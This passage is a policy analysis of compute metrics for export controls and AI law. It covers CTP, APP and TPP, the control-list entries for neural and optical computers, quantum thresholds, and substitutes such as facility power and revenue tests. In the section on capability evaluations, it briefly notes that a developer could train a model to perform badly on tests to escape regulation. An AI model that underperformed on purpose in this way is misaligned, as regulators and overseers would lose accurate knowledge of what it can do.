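Both Crays were well above the original threshold of 0.75 WT. The Ethernet cluster scored less than a hundredth of the threshold because the guide gives a cluster on an industry-standard network the score of its fastest single machine. APP therefore didn't solve the problem of measuring clusters. BIS accepted that it couldn't control them and designed the score around machines it could control. The rule cites Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers as a reason for setting the threshold at that level.

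The guide also covers unusual hardware such as FPGAs. An FPGA's speed depends on what the customer programs it to do, so BIS expected the rating to be based on the manufacturer's experience. One maker, SRC Computers, found by experiment that each of its FPGAs could perform up to 50 operations per clock tick, and the guide uses that number. An analog chip with no agreed peak rate could be rated in a similar way, though a regulator would rely heavily on the manufacturer.

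Another example is a hypothetical server with an attached coprocessor, a specialised chip containing 64 small arithmetic engines. The coprocessor supplies 89 percent of the server's score. Officials had thus anticipated something much like today's accelerators, but only for 64-bit arithmetic.

### Why the score says little about AI chips

BIS deliberately left short numbers out of APP. Cheap microprocessors had gained circuits that used short numbers to process sound and pictures, and according to the 2006 rule, counting these could overstate a system's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Excluding them was sensible for simulating weapons or weather, but it also left out the kind of arithmetic that AI models would later depend on.

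Wassenaar, the group of countries that coordinates these controls, has raised the APP threshold several times, and agreed on 70 WT in 2021. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it scores 67 × 0.3 = 20 WT, and a server with eight of them scores 161, which is over the threshold. The newer B300 has few 64-bit circuits and scores about 0.4 WT. A server with eight B300s therefore scores about 3, far below the threshold, although its TPP is nearly four times that of the H100 server.

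Any chip without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, including Groq's first chip and Cerebras's wafer. Under the network rule, the guide counts InfiniBand, which connects many AI clusters, as an industry-standard network. If BIS still applies that reading, 100,000 H100s joined by InfiniBand have an APP of 161 WT, the same as a single server.

In 2022, BIS added a separate control for AI chips rather than adapting APP, and a year later the new control's score became TPP. Both systems are now in use. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as it stood in August 2026, licence applications had to state an APP for computers and the total TPP for AI hardware, and an AI server can need both.

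### Entries that name a kind of machine

The control list also has entries that cover unconventional computers without using a score. Entry 4A004 covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers", along with equipment and components specially designed for them. It was already on the 2001 list and is still in force. A separate entry, 3A001.a.9, covers "neural network integrated circuits".

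Neither has a performance threshold, so a photonic computer that can barely sort news stories has the same classification as one that could train a frontier model. The reasons for the controls are national security and anti-terrorism, and *Classification Details*, an online copy of the current list, adds regional stability for 4A004. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination, and the 2001 list exempted some shipments worth up to $5,000.

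Whether 4A004 covers a modern chip depends on definitions elsewhere in the regulations, and these are narrower than the names suggest.

Engineers use the term "systolic array" for a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours in step. Google's AI accelerators use one to multiply matrices. The legal definition instead describes a computer whose user can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. That fits an FPGA better than it fits Google's chip, because users can't rearrange the chip's gates.

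The definition of a neural computer requires hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Intel's Loihi 2, a spiking chip with on-chip learning, plausibly qualifies. IBM's NorthPole probably doesn't, because it runs a finished model and doesn't learn from its inputs. Taalas's HC1 is even further from the definition because its base weights are fixed in the wiring.

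To meet the definition, an optical computer must represent data with light and use logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". Light passes directly from one device to the next in a mesh of interferometers, but most photonic processors convert the data back to electronic form after each matrix multiplication. An exporter could argue that the machine as a whole is not directly coupled, while an official could reply that the part doing the multiplication is. Lightmatter's Passage falls outside the definition on either reading because it only carries data between electronic chips.

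The entry for neural-network circuits has the opposite problem, because the regulations don't define the term. Read literally, the entry would cover NorthPole, the HC1 and the AI circuits in ordinary phone processors. Manufacturers ship phone processors worldwide in enormous numbers, so governments evidently read the entry more narrowly, but the wording doesn't show where the limit is.

In 2001, the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* had another entry for optical circuits, which covered signal-processing circuits that contained a laser, a light detector and waveguides (channels for light). Silicon is a poor light source, so many photonic processors use a separate laser. Such a chip could fall outside the entry because it did not contain the laser, regardless of how fast it computed.

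A rule that names a type of machine avoids having to count the machine's operations. But it gives officials no way to separate a laboratory prototype from a serious computer, and what it covers depends on terms that engineers may come to use differently.

### The quantum computer entry

BIS took another approach in September 2024, when it added quantum computers to the list as entry 4A906. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and operates on them with steps called gates. The entry uses the number of working qubits and the error rate of a standard two-qubit gate, both of which engineers already measured. A machine with 34 qubits is covered if that error rate is no more than 0.01 percent. The maximum error rate for coverage rises in steps, to 0.1 percent at 100 qubits and 0.6 percent at 1,100. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits are covered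 whatever their error rate.

Operations per second would be a nearly useless measure for quantum computers. A digital computer that simulated a general 100-qubit machine exactly would have to track 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰. Converting each quantum gate into equivalent digital operations would put the quantum computer above every threshold in AI law, even though it couldn't train a language model.

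It also makes sense to measure qubit count and error rate together, because a useful calculation needs more than a handful of qubits and gates accurate enough to finish before errors ruin it. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, a machine can perform about 10,000 gates on average before an error, compared with about 170 at 0.6 percent. The lowest threshold is still hard to explain by computing power alone, because an ordinary server with about 275 gigabytes of memory can simulate 34 qubits exactly.

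Even this metric is tied to one design. The entry covers machines that compute with gates and some that compute through a sequence of measurements, but excludes quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state. D-Wave sells annealers with thousands of qubits. The exclusion is reasonable because annealers can't run the algorithms that most worry governments, such as those for breaking encryption. But BIS would have to write another entry if annealers became more dangerous than expected.

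The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence for every destination, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The bureau presumes approval for a group of close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decides the rest case by case.

### How long the repairs took, and what prompted them

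The CTP formula lasted about 15 years. Goodman and colleagues described its main weaknesses in 1995, and by 1999 people were proposing alternatives, including counting processors. The U.S. government began its full review only in 2004, nearly a decade after the weaknesses were described. Once officials had accepted that the formula no longer worked, replacing it took about two years. The United States and Japan proposed a new formula in 2005, Wassenaar's 40 members agreed to it that December, and BIS put it into force four months later.

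Industry pressure explains much of the timing of reviews. Computer makers complained whenever ordinary products crossed a threshold, and Goodman and colleagues observed that governments tended to postpone reviews until those complaints became intense. They recommended a review every year. Their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, came out three years later. Companies push to correct rules that cover too much because they lose sales. They don't have the same reason to complain when a rule misses a powerful machine, so an AI metric that undercounts analog or low-communication training could go uncorrected for longer.

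Putting a metric in a statute also slows its replacement. A 1997 defence law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the CTP level for certain countries. BIS had to follow that process in 2006 even though it was abandoning CTP altogether. The EU's training threshold has a similar weakness, since the Commission can change the number fairly easily but the Act itself specifies floating-point operations.

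BIS introduced controls on quantum computers alongside several partner countries, although Wassenaar had not adopted them, and planned to seek wider agreement later. This avoided another delay that waiting for international agreement could have caused.

The comparison with AI is weak in some respects. The older controls were meant to prevent particular tasks with roughly known computing requirements. Goodman and colleagues found that a cluster of military research tasks started at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of operational tasks, including detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000. Once ordinary computers could do a task, controlling faster ones no longer prevented it. By 1995 this was already true of designing a basic nuclear weapon. AI developers, however, keep finding uses for more computing power, so there may be no level at which a faster chip stops being useful.

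Controls based on CTP became less effective because dealers sold thousands of capable microprocessors to buyers nobody tracked. Only a few companies supply leading AI accelerators and their memory, so governments have more control over AI chips than they had over workstations, at least until cheaper chips can do the same work.

CTP and APP both rated digital computers, so moving from one to the other meant changing which operations counted and how much, without anyone having to define an operation. Analog and photonic chips raise the question of what an operation is. The closest precedent is the quantum entry, but it is only two years old, and BIS could base it on measurements that quantum engineers already agreed on. Designers of analog and spiking chips have not yet agreed on such measurements.

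## Parameters that depend less on the hardware

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Training operations and TPP are easy to measure on digital chips but hard to measure on some others. Electricity use, speed on a real task, a model's abilities and a company's spending exist whatever the chips are made of. These substitutes can mostly be defined clearly, but they are often difficult to measure or track.

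| Parameter | Who measures it | When the number exists | Main way it fails | Legal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Utility or site owner | Often years before the site opens | Efficient chips do more per watt | US permitting order of 2025 |
| Speed on a standard task | Manufacturer or laboratory | Once the hardware works | Some hardware can't run the task | No US or EU trigger |
| H100-equivalents | Manufacturer or analyst | Once specifications are known | Answer varies with the specification | Draft treaty |
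| Energy per output | Manufacturer or laboratory | Once the hardware works | Says nothing about total capacity | None |
| Capability evaluation | Developer or outside evaluator | After at least some training | Tests can miss abilities | EU power to designate models |
| Revenue or AI spending | Company accountants | Monthly or yearly | Misses cheap training | California law; federal bill |
| Weighted index | Expert panel, presumably | Partly after release | Scores depend on judgement | None |

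### Facility power

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), an order to speed up permits for data centres. It defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or synthetic data. A project can also qualify for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four government departments designates it.

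How much computing power 100 MW can support depends on the chips. Suppose cooling, networking and other equipment use as much power as the chips, so a 700-watt H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts in total. The last column gives the time to perform 10²⁶ operations, the American training threshold, at 40 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Number on 100 MW | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Days to 10²⁶ |
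|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (400 watts) | 125,000 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 (700 watts) | 71,000 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 41 |
| Nvidia B300 (1,400 watts) | 36,000 | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 32 |
| Device ten times as efficient as the H100 | Any | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 4 |

No single power threshold suits both the H100 and the last device. A site with the last device could match the H100 site on 10 MW, far below the trigger. Lowering the trigger to 10 MW would cover that site, but it would also cover sites with 7,100 H100s, which would need more than a year for the same training run.

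GPUs alone have already produced much of that tenfold change. If the B300s train mostly in 4-bit numbers, their site peaks at 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, nearly eight times the H100 site's 16-bit peak.

A difference in the number of users served may explain most of the much larger jump in efficiency that Kashif and colleagues' figures suggest for IBM's NorthPole. NorthPole cards produced 42 tokens per second per watt, against 0.58 for an H100, so at those rates 1.4 MW of NorthPole cards would match 100 MW of H100s. The H100 was serving one user, while the NorthPole server handled 28 at once. If an H100 could serve 28 users at nearly the same speed each, which seems plausible with such a small model, NorthPole's advantage would fall from 73-fold to less than threefold.

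Power is still an attractive parameter because it is hard to hide and developers must arrange it early. Analog machines draw power like any others. The weakness is in how a rule defines what counts toward the threshold. A cryptocurrency mine that switched 150 MW of existing supply to AI might add no "new load", and a meter doesn't show whether the power is used for AI or other computing. Owners also have an incentive to exceed the American threshold, because doing so gets them faster permits. If the same threshold imposed duties, they might build two 90 MW sites to stay below it.

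### Speed on a standard task

A regulator could time chips on a real task instead of relying on their specifications. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. These timings reflect performance losses that the chips' combined TPP does not. If 1,000 chips finish in 20 minutes and 2,000 take 12, the larger system has twice the TPP but is only 1.67 times as fast, because its chips spend more time waiting for each other.

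A test based on training a standard model gives no score to hardware that can't train it. That rules out Taalas's fixed-weight HC1 and, in practice, most analog and photonic prototypes. Extropic's planned Z1 needs a model with very sparse connections, so it would do badly on an ordinary transformer even if it ran its own models well. MLPerf has an open category that sets only the required quality of the result and lets entrants choose the method. A regulator could copy this, but it would then be testing the designers' skill as well as the machine.

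A rule based on tokens per second would cover the HC1 and other chips that only run models. It would have to specify the model, number format, text length and number of users, since the ranking of chips depends on all of them. Tokens per second is also a poor measure of training performance. Nvidia's H20 generates text for one user faster than the H100 but would take several times as long to train a model.

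Officials would also need someone to run the tests. The January 2026 rule for chip sales to China already requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the declared specifications, and the same laboratory could time a standard task. But the result would come too late for a foundry, which must decide whether it needs a licence before there is a working product to test.

### H100-equivalents

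Analysts often add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, as Epoch AI does for Huawei's output. The unit is easy to picture, but the conversion depends on what the analyst compares.

| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Groq, first chip | 0.38 | 24 | 0.003 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 16 | 6,300 | 0.55 |

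The columns roughly agree for GPUs sold without special restrictions, but differ by factors of up to 11,000 for the others. The HC1 is an extreme case on speed too. It counts as about a seventh of an H100 by its minimum TPP, but as 81 H100s by its speed for a single user of Llama 3.1 8B.

The draft treaty on superintelligence measures computing power in H100-equivalents, while US chip rules use total processing performance (TPP). Dividing TPP by 15,824 gives H100-equivalents, so switching units would not change what the rules cover. H100-equivalents would help with analog hardware only if an agency published and updated a conversion for each type of chip.

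### Energy per output and the weight-change ratio

For neuromorphic chips, Kashif and colleagues propose that manufacturers publish the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. However, recognising digits is an easy task that GPUs are poorly suited to, and the result is weak evidence about language models.

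Energy per output is a poor threshold by itself because a watch and a data centre could have the same value. It would work better as a correction to facility power. Dividing a site's power by its energy per token gives its output in tokens per second, which accounts for differences in chip efficiency if the sites run comparable models. For example, a 100 MW site that uses one joule per token and a 10 MW site that uses a tenth of a joule both produce 100 million tokens per second.

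Their second proposal deals with chips that keep learning in use. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection. A regulator could collect these flags over a period and calculate

$$\text{weight-change ratio}=\frac{\text{connections changed}}{\text{total connections}}$$

If 200 of a model's million connections changed, the ratio is 0.0002. A low, steady ratio suggests that the model is nearly fixed, while a jump suggests new learning or tampering. Kashif and colleagues propose restricting any model whose ratio exceeds a set limit.

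This would help answer the EU's unresolved question of when training ends on such a chip. However, the ratio counts changes without measuring their effect, and a few well-chosen changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Analog weights also drift without any learning rule acting on them, and the ratio would not detect this drift.

### Capability evaluations

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, since the other numbers are meant to indicate capability. Evaluators either score the model on a fixed set of tasks (benchmarking) or try by hand to draw out dangerous behaviour (red-teaming).

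*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why capability tests are hard to use as a legal trigger. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and small changes in the prompt change the score. There is no standard for which tests to use or at what stage to run them. The stage matters because the article cites improvements after training that are worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could train the model to do badly. The developer also gets the result after paying for training, whereas anyone can estimate training operations in advance.

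None of these objections concerns hardware, and a test works the same way on a photonic processor as on a GPU. But engineers may have to tune a network separately for each analog chip, so a result from one chip doesn't fully establish how the network will behave on another. And if a spiking chip keeps learning after the test, its result gradually goes out of date.

The EU already uses capability as a second basis for applying its rules, through the Commission's power to designate models. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a compute threshold for now but says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model falls.

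### Revenue and research spending

Company size is now the criterion that American proposals most often add to compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the strongest version of the argument, proposing that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's size can be measured from its accounts whether it buys GPUs or laser-based hardware.

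The details vary:

| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
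| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |

Of these, only California's law is in force. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) grew out of a June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That draft defined large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. LegiScan lists the bill's last action as referral to committee on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

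Whether a rule joins its financial tests with "and" or "or" matters more than the dollar amounts. A laboratory that spends $3 billion over three years but has no product or revenue isn't a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, though it would meet the financial test in Anthropic's framework if its research spending exceeded $1 billion in a year.

For unusual hardware, the most important feature of these rules is that a developer must meet both the money and compute tests. All four rows keep a training threshold in operations, and the money test only narrows the group that meets it. A company could spend $5 billion on training with analog machines and still have no duties under any of the four, if it reasonably concluded that the machines performed no countable operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends independent thresholds for cost and compute.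 If passing either were enough, the cost threshold would cover the analog developer.

Spending thresholds depend on which costs are counted. *Practical Principles* argues that developers should count all of a project's costs, because leaving out items such as discarded branches of training would let them keep much of their work from regulators. It would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. The FRONTIER Act instead counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company with $950 million of development costs would pass the $1 billion threshold by spending another $60 million on safety tests. This creates an odd incentive to spend less on safety tests, though a small one for companies of this size.

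Spending also becomes a worse measure of capability as training gets cheaper. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, earlier experiments and buying the chips, but it suggests that a capable model's final training run can cost far less than $1 billion. More efficient hardware would lower that cost further.

### A weighted index

Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes combining 13 factors. An evaluator scores each factor from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Training compute has a weight of 7 percent, the same as novel architectures and substrates, which include photonic chips and living brain tissue. Emergent capabilities and autonomy have the highest weights, at 11 percent each. The other factors include algorithmic efficiency, inference compute, distributed training and open-source release.

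A small photonic machine might score 10 for its substrate, which adds 0.7 to its total. A GPU-trained frontier model that scores 10 for compute gains the same 0.7. Watson gives weight to new substrates because they could make compute thresholds obsolete or hard to audit. But the substrate points depend on how unfamiliar the hardware is, and they would stay the same if the photonic machine became a thousand times more powerful.

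Read literally, the index also scores alignment in the wrong direction. "Value alignment", which measures how well a system's goals match human values, and "deceptiveness" each have a weight of 8 percent, so a perfectly aligned and honest system gains 0.8, the same as a completely misaligned and deceptive one. Reversing the alignment scale would fix this. A more serious problem is that evaluators could disagree about most of the scores, and a developer near the limit would have 13 scores to dispute.

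### Exact figures and functional wording

Legislators can set a threshold of "a TPP of 4,800 or more", or they can add "or equivalent performance". With the first version, a chip designer knows whether the rule covers a chip before paying to manufacture it. The second would cover an analog chip with no TPP, but the designer would have to guess whether officials would compare arithmetic, memory bandwidth or something else. A foundry would find it even harder to tell whether the chip was covered, since it may know little more than the chip's area and manufacturing process.

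The FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer who misread a vague definition for three months could owe $90 million.

In 2026, officials worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, so the White House used existing export-control law to order the company to suspend access for foreign users. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid the risk of breaking the order. The government acted quickly on a specific concern, which a fixed numerical threshold might not have allowed, but no developer could have calculated in advance that the restriction would apply.

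Vague drafting can also postpone difficult decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed federal framework gives much more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or threshold definitions. Policymakers would have to supply most of those methods and definitions later.

The EU's arrangement avoids much of the uncertainty. A developer can calculate whether a model passes 10²⁵ operations, and the vaguer test of equivalent capability takes effect only when the Commission decides that a particular model meets it. The same method would work for chips. BIS could keep its exact scores for chips that have them, publish a conversion for each analog or photonic type as it appears, and give individual opinions on the rest, as it already does for some foundry questions. The drawback is that a new kind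 of chip would remain outside the rule until officials noticed it.

### Powers to amend the figures

An exact figure is less of a problem if someone can change it quickly. The Commission can amend the EU's training threshold by delegated act, but the figure is still the original 10²⁵.

BIS has been far more active. Since it issued the first AI chip controls in October 2022, it has added or changed numerical limits on chips, memory, manufacturing or remote access in at least five rounds: October 2023, December 2024, January 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. It can put an interim rule into force first and take comments afterwards, as it did in November. The speed has drawbacks, since BIS had to correct its December 2024 limits for memory chips after six weeks. Frequent rulemaking also doesn't mean that BIS revisits every number regularly. The main TPP threshold has stayed at 4,800 since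 October 2023.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, with a review at least every two years. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If sparse models need a seventh of the operations that dense models do, as Ant Group's experiments suggest, a limit of 10²⁶ for dense models corresponds to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ for sparse ones. The Under Secretary couldn't change the unit either, so only Congress could replace "integer or floating-point operations".

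Other proposals are stricter or looser. Anthropic's June framework recommends a review at least once a year. The company's draft bill, which leaked in October, is looser on evaluation standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the bill for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, while also overriding state laws. Stronger rules would then need an act of Congress.

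A fixed review date helps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. The article also discusses a threshold that would adjust automatically because it is measured in "effective compute" relative to a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. It cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁵ operations set in 2023 would fall to about 6 × 10²³ three years later. There is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, though, and it would correct for better algorithms but not for hardware that has no operations to count.

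### The case for leaving the parameters alone

Nearly all frontier training is done on GPUs and similar digital chips, even for models that later run on unusual hardware, and the current parameters are clearly defined for those chips. Rewriting the rules now would mean choosing units for other machines before their engineers have agreed on any, and a bad choice could be as hard to remove as a bad GPU metric.

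Legislators also have a more urgent problem with conventional digital hardware, because a growing number of models trained on it are expected to exceed fixed compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the growth in frontier training compute at 350 million-fold over 13 years. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Counting analog operations correctly would not solve this problem, but revenue and spending tests would at least keep the heavier duties on large companies.

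This argument is strongest for training thresholds and weaker for chip controls, because hardware that only runs models doesn't require a breakthrough in training. Taalas's HC1 already works, and its TPP may put it outside the controls.

If officials wait, they may also learn of a change too late, because a developer who trains a large model on analog hardware may have no duty to tell them. Legislators could keep every existing number and require a company to notify officials when it spends more than a set amount on training with hardware that has no agreed operation count. Almost no company would have to file a notice today, so the requirement would cost little.
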